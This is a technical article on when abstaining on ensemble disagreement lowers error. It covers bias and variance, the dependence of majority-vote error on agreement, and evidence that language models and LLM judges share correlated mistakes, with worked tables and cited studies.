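James uses "variance" for how much the predictions scatter and "variance effect" for how much this scatter changes the error. The variance effect is always a component of error, but it can be negative. In a two-class task, it is (1 − 2n)m on unbiased examples and −(1 − 2n)m on biased ones. Agreement measures the variance, but the argument depends on the variance effect.

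Cooper and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding Domingos's definitions, but neither fixes the argument. One is that a close majority can easily flip, but such a flip barely changes member error. With 5% noise and a minority share of 0.49, member error is 49.1% if the majority has the optimal label and 50.9% if it doesn't. Bias matters most when the members agree, and in that case the majority is stable.

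The other concerns unequal costs for false positives and false negatives. Their experiments weight both errors equally, so this doesn't affect the results they report. Domingos also proves a version of his theorem for two-class tasks with unequal costs. In that version, variance still reduces the loss on biased examples, by an amount that depends on the ratio of the costs.

### What disagreement guarantees about member error

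The abstention set usually has the higher member error, and one can confirm this without estimating bias or noise. But it doesn't "necessarily" have the higher error, even with equal bias and noise, so Cooper and colleagues' argument is weaker than their conclusion.

In a two-class task, the fraction of members that are wrong on an example is m if the recorded label matches the majority vote and 1 − m if it doesn't. Since m is at most 1/2, averaging over the abstention set puts u between m_A and 1 − m_A. An abstention set with a mean minority share of 0.40 therefore has a member error between 40% and 60%, whatever the bias or noise. In the reversals above, the retained set's error therefore had to be more than 40%.

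So if the mean minority share in the abstention set exceeds the average member's error on the full test set, u also exceeds that error, and abstaining must lower member error on that test set.

On Old Adult, the average random forest had an error of 17%, and every abstained example has between 15 and 50 dissenters among the 101 members. The rule passes the test if these examples average at least 18 dissenters, which is very likely given that range. A rule with a looser threshold or a less accurate ensemble may fail the test and still lower error, but the only way to know whether it does is to compare u and v on labelled examples.

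The guarantee doesn't apply to the ensemble's vote. If 40% of members are wrong on each example in the abstention set, the vote is still right on all of them.

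## How the majority vote's error depends on agreement

In a very large ensemble, the size of the majority has no effect on the vote's chance of being right. Suppose 51% of members predict the optimal label for an example. The vote outputs that label, just as it would if every member predicted it, and is wrong only when the recorded label differs from the optimal one. If 51% predict the other label, the vote outputs that one instead. So:

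- vote error on an unbiased example = **n**
- vote error on a biased example = **1 − n**

Neither formula for the majority vote's error contains the minority share, m. The formulas for member error are the same except that they add or subtract (1 − 2n)m to account for disagreement.

Domingos relates bias and variance to the margin, which in a two-class task is the share of members that are right minus the share that are wrong. The vote is right when the margin is positive. The margin's absolute value is 1 − 2m, where m is the share of members in the minority, so it can be calculated from agreement alone, but whether the margin is positive cannot.

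### When abstaining gains the vote nothing

If a fraction β of the examples in a set are biased and all have the same noise, averaging the two formulas gives:

vote error = n + β(1 − 2n)

If the abstention set and the retained set have the same β and n, they also have the same vote error, and abstaining gains the vote nothing. Take the earlier example with 5% noise, 10% of examples biased in both sets, and mean minority shares of 0.40 and 0.05. If the rule abstains on 20% of examples, the error rates are:

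| | All examples | Abstained | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 22.6% | 42.8% | 17.6% |
| Vote of a very large ensemble | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |

Abstaining lowers a single member's error by 5 points, but for the majority vote it discards a fifth of the predictions and leaves the error rate on the rest unchanged.

This is a problem for Cooper and colleagues' argument. Their algorithm outputs a vote, and if bias and noise are equal in the abstention and retained sets, as they assume, a very large ensemble's vote has the same error on both. On Old Adult, they report an error of about 40% on the abstention set, compared with 8% on the retained set. If the 40% is the vote's error, the abstained examples were probably more often biased, or noisier, than the retained ones.

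Abstaining can also raise the vote's error while lowering the average member's error. Suppose 30% of retained examples are biased and none of the abstained ones are, with everything else unchanged. The vote's error is then 5% on the abstained examples and 32% on the retained ones, so abstaining raises it from 26.6% to 32%. The average member's error falls from 35.2% to 33.8%.

If the abstention set and the retained set have the same noise rate n, the vote's error on the abstention set minus its error on the retained set is (1 − 2n) times the difference in their biased fractions. Whether abstaining helps the vote therefore depends on whether bias is more common where members disagree.

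### Why close splits often contain more vote errors

There is a general reason to expect more bias near an even split. The argument below is derived from the formulas above, not from experiments.

Let q be the share of members that predict the optimal label on an example, and let f(q) be the density of q over the examples, which describes how common each value is. An example with a minority share of m is either unbiased, with q = 1 − m, or biased, with q = m. The biased fraction of examples with that minority share is therefore:

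β(m) = f(m) / (f(m) + f(1 − m))

As m approaches 1/2, so does 1 − m. If f is continuous and positive at 1/2, f(m) and f(1 − m) approach the same positive value, so β(m) approaches 1/2. The vote's error then approaches n + (1 − 2n)/2, which is 1/2 whatever the noise. For instance, if many examples have 51% of members on the optimal label, about as many should have 49%. The vote's error is n on the first group and 1 − n on the second, which averages to about 1/2 across both.

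So if the majority vote's error is below 50%, abstaining on sufficiently even splits lowers it. The argument doesn't determine how even the splits must be, since that depends on the shape of f.

*Estimating a sharp convergence bound for randomized ensembles* (2013) similarly assumes that the share of votes for a class has a smooth density near 1/2 within each true class. Such a density exists if the inputs are continuous measurements with a density of their own and the vote share changes smoothly with them. Data with a few categorical features may not meet this condition, because many records are then identical and the vote shares cluster at a few values. The density must also be positive at 1/2, which smoothness doesn't guarantee, so the argument doesn't apply if the members never split evenly.

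A Beta density makes the pattern concrete. Beta densities are a standard family of curves for proportions, in which f(q) is proportional to q^(a − 1) × (1 − q)^(b − 1). If a exceeds b by 2, then f(m)/f(1 − m) is (m/(1 − m))², and:

β(m) = m² / (m² + (1 − m)²)

Without noise, β(m) is also the vote's error at that minority share.

| Minority share (m) | Vote error | Member error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.2% | 11.0% |
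| 0.20 | 5.9% | 23.5% |
| 0.30 | 15.5% | 36.2% |
| 0.40 | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

With 5% noise, the majority vote's error would be 6.1% at a minority share of 0.10 and 32.7% at 0.40. If a exceeded b by only 1, the noise-free error would equal the minority share. If a and b were equal, the error would be 50% at every level of agreement, so abstaining would not help.

The overall gain depends on a and b themselves. With a = 3 and b = 1, f(q) is 3q², and the vote is wrong on 12.5% of examples. If the rule abstains when more than a quarter of members dissent, it predicts on 59% of examples, and its error on those is 2.6%.

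### Unanimous mistakes

Even if the density is smooth near 1/2, many examples can still lie near q = 0, where almost all members make the same mistake. Suppose some share of the examples has q = 0 and the rest follow the density 3q². The rule again abstains when more than a quarter of members dissent.

| Share of examples with q = 0 | Vote error, all | Vote error, abstained | Vote error, retained |
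|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 26.9% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 21.3% | 26.9% | 18.0% |
| 20% | 30.0% | 26.9% | 31.5% |

The rule retains all the unanimous mistakes, so it raises the vote's error when they make up more than about 16.5% of examples. A stricter condition for abstaining would still help, as the density argument predicts. With 20% unanimous mistakes, abstaining only when more than 40% of members dissent lowers the error from 30% to 28.6%.

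It is hard to know in advance whether data will have such a cluster. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) gives some evidence from three language models, each of which answered 150 questions 16 times. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), so on about 12% of questions none of the responses was right.

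This is evidence of a cluster near q = 0, but weaker evidence that agreement would fail to flag those questions. The questions had many possible answers, so 16 wrong responses could all differ. Sixteen responses are also too few to distinguish a q of zero from a small one. If each response had a 10% chance of being right, all 16 would be wrong about 19% of the time.

The accuracy of the members and of the vote doesn't determine whether abstaining will help. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, constructs several sets of examples on which a single member is wrong exactly 25% of the time but voting has very different effects. The table lists four of these sets and adds what would happen if a very large ensemble abstained when more than a quarter of its members dissented.

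| Share of members that are right | Vote error, all | Examples abstained | Vote error, retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on three-quarters of examples, 0% on the rest | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 90% on 70% of examples, 40% on the rest | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 51% on 51% of examples, 100% on the rest | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| 100% on 58.3%, 60% on 20.8%, 20% on 20.8% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 26.3% |

In the second row, abstaining removes every mistake. In the third, it discards half the predictions, all of which are correct. In the last, it discards examples that the majority vote gets right by 60 to 40 and keeps examples that the vote gets wrong by 80 to 20.

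The majority vote's accuracy doesn't determine how its error varies with agreement, even if that accuracy is known for every ensemble size. Liu proves that adding equal numbers of examples at q and 1 − q, while removing equal numbers at another such pair, leaves the accuracy unchanged at every size. He gives two smooth densities that produce identical accuracy curves, yet by the formula for β(m), the vote's error on nearly unanimous examples is 37.5% under one and 12.5% under the other. Measuring how error varies with agreement therefore requires sorting labelled examples by agreement and counting the mistakes.

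### Small ensembles

So far the ensemble has been large enough for the vote to match the view of most possible members. A small ensemble can miss it by chance. If M is odd and the members are independent draws, the vote misses the optimal label when at most (M − 1)/2 members predict it, which has probability:

Σ (M choose j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(M − j), summed over j from 0 to (M − 1)/2

| Members (M) | q = 0.55 | q = 0.60 | q = 0.90 |
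|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 40.7% | 31.7% | 0.9% |
| 25 | 30.6% | 15.4% | under 0.01% |
| 101 | about 16% | about 2% | under 0.01% |

Here "independent" means that each member comes from a fresh random draw of the training process, with q fixed for the example. Members' mistakes can still be correlated across examples.

Chance errors are concentrated where members disagree, so abstaining can help a small ensemble even when bias and noise are equal in the abstained and retained sets. In the earlier example with 10% bias and 5% noise, suppose every abstained example has a minority share of exactly 0.40 and every retained one exactly 0.05. Abstaining then lowers the error of a five-member vote from 18.6% to 14.1%, but the same abstentions lower the error of a 101-member vote only from 14.3% to 14.0%.

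In practice, an ensemble has to estimate agreement from the same votes it uses to predict, which also makes close splits less reliable. On an example with a given q, the odds that the majority has the optimal label are (q/(1 − q))^d to 1, where d is the number of votes by which it wins. If q is 0.6, a majority that wins by one vote misses the optimal label 40% of the time, whether the count is 3 to 2 or 51 to 50. A single member has the same error rate, though a 51 to 50 split is rare at this q. If all five members of an ensemble agree, the error rate falls to 11.6%.

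Adding members can remove some of the errors that abstaining would otherwise catch. In the third row of the table of Liu's examples, on about half the examples, 51% of members are right. With 101 members, the vote is wrong on about 21% of all examples, and abstaining on close splits removes all these mistakes. A much larger ensemble would make none of them.

On biased examples, adding members makes the vote worse. Liu shows that going from 2k + 1 members to 2k + 3 raises the vote's accuracy when q > 1/2 and lowers it when q < 1/2, because two extra votes can change the outcome only when the existing vote is decided by one. In the second row of the table, accuracy rises from 75% with one member to 78.9% with five, then falls toward 70%. When f is smooth near 1/2, most of the gains and losses near that point cancel, and the remaining effect of chance on the vote's overall error shrinks roughly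 in proportion to 1/M.

### More than two labels

With more than two classes, a very large ensemble outputs the class its members predict most often, even if fewer than half of them predict it. *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* (2023) proves that as members are added, the vote's error on an example goes to 0 if the correct class is the most likely vote, and to 1 if some other class is more likely.

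*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that a majority vote of K members fails to return the most likely answer with probability at most (A − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2), where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. The bound is loose. For 101 members and two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, it gives 13%, while the true probability of failure is about 2%.

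Self-consistency can rank examples the wrong way round when there are three or more labels. Liu compares members that concentrate their mistakes on one wrong label with members that spread them over two. Suppose 40% of members are right in both cases:

| Votes for the right label and the two wrong ones | Self-consistency | Large ensemble's vote |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60%, 0% | 0.52 | Wrong |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.34 | Right |

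A rule that abstains when self-consistency is below 0.5 would keep the mistake and discard the correct answer. The density argument also needs to change, because near a tie between the two leading labels, the vote picks the optimal label about half the time if it is one of those two, and never otherwise.

Language models' mistakes are often scattered across many different answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 responses from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single response was right about 27% of the time. Correct responses formed a majority on only 20% of problems, but the most common answer was right on 45%. So on at least a quarter of the problems, the most common answer was right without a majority, and an abstention rule that required a majority would have rejected it.

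The vote's accuracy on these problems levelled off near 45% after about 64 responses, although 88% of them had at least one right response among the 256. Bay and Yearick used a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and up to 10,000 responses to each grade-school mathematics problem. Every problem had at least one right response, so none had a q of exactly zero, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 87%. The remaining mistakes came from problems on which a wrong answer was more common than the right one, and more responses only make the vote more certain to return that wrong answer.

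### When voting itself lowers error

For averaged numerical predictions, disagreement always measures the gain from combining members. Krogh and Vedelsby proved this in 1994 with what became known as the ambiguity decomposition. If the ensemble outputs the average of its members' predictions, then on every example:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

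For example, suppose three members predict hospital stays of 8, 11 and 14 days, and the patient stays 10. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their average prediction is 11, and their squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 7 − 6 = 1.

The zero-gain result also holds for squared loss, for the same reason. In the earlier hospital example, members had higher error on one group of patients only because their variance was higher there. Averaging a very large ensemble removes the variance and leaves an error of 5 for both groups, so abstaining on the high-variance group would lower the error of a single member but not of the average.

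Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, warn that people often wrongly cite the ambiguity decomposition as the reason all ensembles work. In the form above, it holds only for squared loss and a plain average. They extend it to some other losses, each with its own way of combining predictions, but prove that no such formula exists for zero-one loss. Whatever the combining method, the difference between member error and ensemble error depends on the label. Suppose the members split 60 to 40 on an example. Voting lowers the error from 40% to 0 if the majority is right but raises it from 60% to 100% if the majority is wrong, even though the disagreement is the same.

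*Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (2021) gives an example in which voting raises error. Three classifiers are each wrong on 10% of examples, and each pair errs together on a different 5% while the third classifier is right, so the majority vote is wrong on 15%. All of these mistakes occur on 2 to 1 splits, so abstaining unless all three classifiers agree would avoid every error and still give predictions on the other 85% of examples.

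Theisen and colleagues define competence, their condition for voting not to raise error, in terms of W, the share of members that are wrong on an example. An ensemble is competent if, for every t from 0 to 1/2:

P(t ≤ W < 1/2) ≥ P(1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

The three classifiers fail this condition at t = 1/3, because W is 2/3 on 15% of examples and never 1/3. Theisen and colleagues also report slight violations in their appendix, on two of the seven language tasks they tested, and suggest these may be noise from small test sets. In *How many classifiers do we need?*, Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) point out that any exact tie violates the condition at t = 1/2. They prove that a slightly weaker version, together with a fixed tie-breaking rule, guarantees that voting doesn't raise error.

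Abstaining can raise the error even when the ensemble is competent. The mixture above, with 20% unanimous mistakes, is competent because unanimous mistakes affect the condition only at t = 0, where the condition requires only that the vote be right at least half the time. Voting lowers the error on this mixture from 40% to 30%, but abstaining when more than a quarter of members dissent raises it to 31.5%.

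To estimate how much voting helps, Theisen and colleagues divide the rate at which two random members disagree by the average member's error, and call the result the disagreement-error ratio (DER). They compare it with the ensemble improvement rate (EIR), the fraction of member error that voting removes. For a competent two-class ensemble:

DER ≥ EIR ≥ DER − 1

In the example with 10% bias, if every abstained example again has a minority share of 0.40 and every retained one has 0.05, the ratio is 1.12 on the abstention set and 0.54 on the retained set. Voting removes 67% of member error on the abstention set and 20% on the retained set, so it already corrects much of the error on high-disagreement examples.

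In experiments, the two quantities rose together almost linearly, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings. Neural networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly often had ratios below 1 and gained little from voting. So did 25 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on small datasets. Random forests gained much more, even after their trees fitted the training data perfectly.

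Kim and colleagues define polarization as the vote's error divided by the average of W². In a two-class task, the average of W² is the probability that two random members are both wrong, which equals member error minus half the disagreement rate. They conjecture that polarization stays below 4/3 for independently trained neural networks that fit their training data perfectly, and this held for all but one of the ensembles of this kind that they tested. Using 4/3 and measurements from only three networks, they closely predicted the vote error of larger ensembles on several image datasets.

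Such a prediction can help someone decide whether to train more members, but not whether to abstain. The density 3q² and the last row of the table of Liu's examples both have a member error of 25% and a polarization of 1.25. Abstaining when more than a quarter of members dissent cuts the vote's error from 12.5% to 2.6% for the density, but raises it from 20.8% to 26.3% for Liu's example.

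## Checking for errors that the models share

Adding the same amount to every member's prediction changes the ensemble's error but not its disagreement. In the earlier example, three members predict hospital stays of 8, 11 and 14 days for a patient who stays 10. Their mean is 11, so the ensemble's squared error is 1, and the average squared distance of the predictions from that mean is 6. Suppose a mistake in the training records leads every member to predict five days more. The predictions become 13, 16 and 19, and their average squared distance from the mean is still 6, but the ensemble's squared error is now 36.

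In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) writes each member's prediction as the sum of the true value, an error b that all members share, and the member's own deviation. The deviations average to zero, so the ensemble's error is exactly b. Any measure of disagreement compares the members with one another, so b cancels out.

In a two-class task, the equivalent is reversing every vote, which leaves the minority share unchanged. If the members produce probabilities, a shared offset can even remove disagreement from the vote count. Three members that predict a 45%, 48% and 55% chance of reoffending split 2 to 1. Adding 20 points to each prediction makes the vote unanimous, although the probabilities are as far apart as before.

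Finding an error that the models share requires information beyond their votes. This information can come from correct labels, models built differently, or logical relations between questions.

### How much error can be shared

Zerhoudi measured the shared error in an ensemble of six language models, including GPT-4o and Mistral Large, from four families. Each model answered survey questions as if it were a random person from a given country. Zerhoudi compared the answers to 60 questions in 12 countries with real responses from two international surveys. The shared component made up 58% of the variance in the models' errors (95% confidence interval 53% to 65%).

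About two-thirds of that component was the same in every country. If the models overstate support for an option by 15 points in both France and Japan, both national figures are wrong, but the difference between them is right. Disagreement therefore predicted errors in differences between countries better than errors in single-country figures. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly more than 10 percentage points off. The models disagreed more on an invalid estimate than on a valid one 87% of the time for differences, but only 71% of the time for single-country figures.

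Zerhoudi then estimated the shared error for each question and answer option from seven of the countries, and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The average error of the single-country estimates fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The disagreement scores did not change, because every model received the same correction. Using offsets from unrelated questions instead raised the error to about 24.6 points. The correction reduced the error by 12.3 points on the third of questions whose errors varied least from country to country, but by only 1.9 points on the third whose errors varied most. So a shared error can be corrected if it repeats across cases and some of those cases have labels.

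The same study tested an abstention rule on the differences between countries. Sending the 20% with the most disagreement to human assessment lowered the share of invalid estimates among the rest from 63.7% to 54.8%. The rule made few mistakes about what to remove: the paper's unweighted counts imply that more than 90% of the referred differences with a clear verdict were invalid. But more than half of the retained ones were invalid too, despite their lower disagreement. (These percentages leave out roughly half of all the differences, for which the samples were too small to give a verdict.)

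Disagreement doesn't help identify errors when the models share nearly all of their error. Zerhoudi also scored the models on the full distribution of answers to each question. Shared error made up 94% of the error variance in that test, and ranking estimates by disagreement identified the invalid ones slightly worse than chance.

### Labelling a sample of agreed cases

The most direct check is to draw a random sample from the retained set, find the correct answer for each case and count the vote's mistakes. The rule already sends disputed cases to a reviewer, so harmful errors are more likely to go unnoticed among the agreed ones. If someone labels 200 agreed cases and finds no mistakes, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs up to 1.8%. With 10 mistakes, it runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. The labels have to come from a source unlikely to repeat the ensemble's mistakes, which may rule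 out another language model. A human reviewer shouldn't see the vote before labeling, since it may sway them.

Error can remain high even when agreement is high. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 participants in a graduate course each put a set of questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of questions. The majority answer was wrong on 48% of those, compared with 52% of all questions. Abstaining when agreement was below 80% would have left almost a quarter of the questions unanswered and lowered the error rate by only four percentage points.

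The same rule would have worked much better for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, keeping 59% of questions and cutting the error from 42% to 28%. A smaller test with ten samples per question gave mixed results for later Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions and was wrong on 36% of those, only slightly below its overall error of 42%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of questions with high agreement and 37% overall.

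More sampling would not have exposed many of these mistakes. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though the participants each wrote their own prompts. Ding acknowledges that some of those questions may have a wrong answer key.

Reading the mistakes that models agree on can also show why they made them. One example is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026). They gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and examined the ten questions that the fewest models got right. Two depended on a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and one on a court ruling too recent for the models to have seen. In two others the right option was "both" or "none", but models tended to choose a more specific one. Another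 question was faulty because an option gave a figure as "thirty percent (10%)". Supplying the missing documents would fix some of these errors, but adding more models that had never seen those documents would not.

### Repeated samples of one model

Many ensembles of language models are a single model sampled several times. Disagreement among the samples measures how much the model's answers vary by chance. It can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, however many samples are drawn.

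In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, to estimate quantities that nobody could be expected to know exactly. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions and measured errors in orders of magnitude. Across questions, the errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two samples from the same model and 0.59 between two different models.

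The samples were nevertheless independent in the sense used earlier for ensemble members. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted a model's average error on a question, the samples' remaining errors were unrelated to each other. The correlation comes from the average error, which every sample shares. Averaging 30 samples therefore reduced a model's error by a median of only 1.7%. If the samples had also been unbiased on each question, the same averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

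Letting members discuss their answers can make agreement even less informative. After three rounds of debate among copies of a model, the spread of answers had fallen by 93%, but the variance of the shared error had changed by less than 1%. An abstention rule should therefore use the answers members give before seeing one another's.

*The Hot Mess of AI* gives a reason to expect repeated samples to be more useful on long tasks. It sampled a fixed model at least 30 times per question to estimate bias and variance, then calculated the fraction of the total error that came from variance. On tasks that included science questions and software repairs, this fraction rose with the length of the reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The rise isn't only because harder questions take more reasoning. Among answers to the same question, those with longer-than-median reasoning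 also had a larger variance fraction, at about the same accuracy.

The two studies are compatible. Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off the models' extended reasoning and used a low sampling temperature, which makes answers less random. When a reasoning model is sampled on hard problems, its mistakes should vary more between samples and so show up more often as disagreement.

Shared error can be large even when variance makes up most of the total error. Suppose an easy group of questions has a total error of 0.20, a quarter of it from variance, and a hard group has a total error of 0.60, of which 60% is variance. The bias term is 0.15 in the easy group and 0.24 in the hard one. *The Hot Mess of AI* also found that averaging several samples from o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of samples and left the bias unchanged. The paper's measurements each covered one model,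 so they don't show whether a differently trained model would make the same mistakes.

### Comparing separately trained models

A second model can expose a shared error only if it doesn't make the same one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this fails. Suppose two models judge a set of false claims. The first wrongly accepts a fraction p₁ of them and the second a fraction p₂, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ. The fraction that both accept, which they call false agreement, is:

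false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected from independent mistakes, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. In the example, the models have error rates of 10% and 5%. If their mistakes were independent, both models would be wrong on 0.5% of claims. If the weaker model also made every mistake that the better one made, both would be wrong on 5%, ten times as many. The table gives values between these limits, calculated with the formula.

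| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Better model's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

The two middle correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured. They studied 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets, mostly with probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet mixing families lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.35 but raised false agreement slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

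Mixing families helped so little because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The rest is p₁p₂, which depends only on the models' accuracy, so a small loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit of diversity. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, are both wrong on 9.8% of them. Replacing one with a model from another family that has a correlation of 0.26 with the remaining model, but an error rate of 25%, lowers this only to 9.5%. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

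Recent frontier models make many of the same mistakes even when different companies train them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested language models as judges that pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula above, two such judges with 8% error are both wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their mistakes were independent. Disagreement between them would reveal only about 40% of either judge's mistakes.

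Across six frontier models, the average correlation was about the same between judges from different companies (0.42) as among three versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). It was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one. Hossain and colleagues suggest that models of similar ability make similar mistakes, but their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

Researchers often summarise such correlations as an effective number of members. If n errors have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has the same variance as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026) report this effective number for panels of language-model judges. The judges in *SynthAVE* checked product data for online shops.

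| Source | Ensemble | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 samples of one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier judges | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 open-weight judges | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The effective number shows why each judge's vote shouldn't be treated as separate evidence, but it doesn't predict how often the combined vote is right. On the same 400 pairs, five open-weight judges had an effective number of 2.8 and their combined vote was right 70.5% of the time. The three frontier judges had an effective number of 1.4 and were right 93.3% of the time. Combining all six frontier judges with the five open-weight ones raised the effective number to 3.8, but accuracy was 91.5%, slightly lower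 than for the three alone. On a second dataset, where the frontier judges were less accurate, the same combination was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three.

### When the members' mistakes coincide

With three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine how well abstaining works. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and any two of them are both wrong on 10. Both rows below fit these counts.

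| Questions with 0, 1, 2 and 3 models wrong | Majority vote error | Unanimous questions | Error on unanimous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 0, 10 | 10% | 70 | 14.3% |
| 70, 0, 30, 0 | 30% | 70 | 0% |

Both rows have the same error rates, correlations and number of unanimous questions. But answering only when all three models agree raises the vote's error in the first row and removes every mistake in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires counting how often the models are all wrong on the same question.

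Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared the errors of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. The gap grew with the number of models, as expected if every model fails a few problems for the same reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

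The number of questions that every model gets wrong also depends on the question format. Chen put the same 79 science questions to a pool of models with and without answer options. With four options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without options, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. An abstention rule could still catch some of those 10, because models that are all wrong can give different answers. It is most likely to miss an error when the models give the same wrong answer.

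Manrique and colleagues found that the models that got a Colombian law question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this average includes questions that only one model got wrong, where a match is automatic, it overstates how often mistakes coincide. Ding found a similar pattern across providers. Of the 14 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10, compared with about five expected by chance.

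Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, because the vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. That comparison depends on the models' unequal ability as well as their shared mistakes, since the weakest model scored 57.7% and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, so the vote beat that average by almost 10 points. Voting would therefore help someone who doesn't know which model is best, even though using the best model alone is more accurate.

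In the same data, abstaining looks more promising than voting. All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions and all were wrong on only 5. On the other 205 (67%), some models were right and others wrong. An ensemble that answered only when all 15 agreed would therefore have made at most 5 mistakes on about 100 questions. Its error rate would be 5% or less, compared with 15.7% for the vote on all questions and 9.5% for Gemini, but it would leave two-thirds of the questions unanswered. An ensemble with a looser rule would answer more questions but make more shared mistakes, since on 27 questions at least 12 of the 15 models were wrong.

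Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether they make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They estimated how much structure each pair of models shared by measuring how well their answers compressed together, after adjusting for length and the characters used. Pairs that shared less structure tended to choose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks.

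Sets of five models chosen with this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under a simple majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable sets. But when sets answered only if at least four of their five models agreed, the chosen sets, which were more diverse, answered fewer questions and were right about as often when they did answer, so they had no advantage at equal coverage.

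### Logical consistency checks

Some mistakes can be detected without labels by checking whether a model accepts contradictory claims. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with one that contradicts it, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72", so exactly one claim in each pair is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they have made the same mistake by accepting the false one.

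The fraction of pairs on which both models accept both claims is therefore a lower bound on false agreement. In the worked example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The check catches these 6, so it gives a lower bound of 6%, while the actual rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts only the false claim. Such answers are consistent, so without labels they look like correct ones.

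Further analysis of the same answers could not close this gap, because the same verdicts could be a shared mistake or a shared correct answer, depending on which claim in a pair is true. A consistency check can therefore prove that models share errors, but it can't rule out shared errors.

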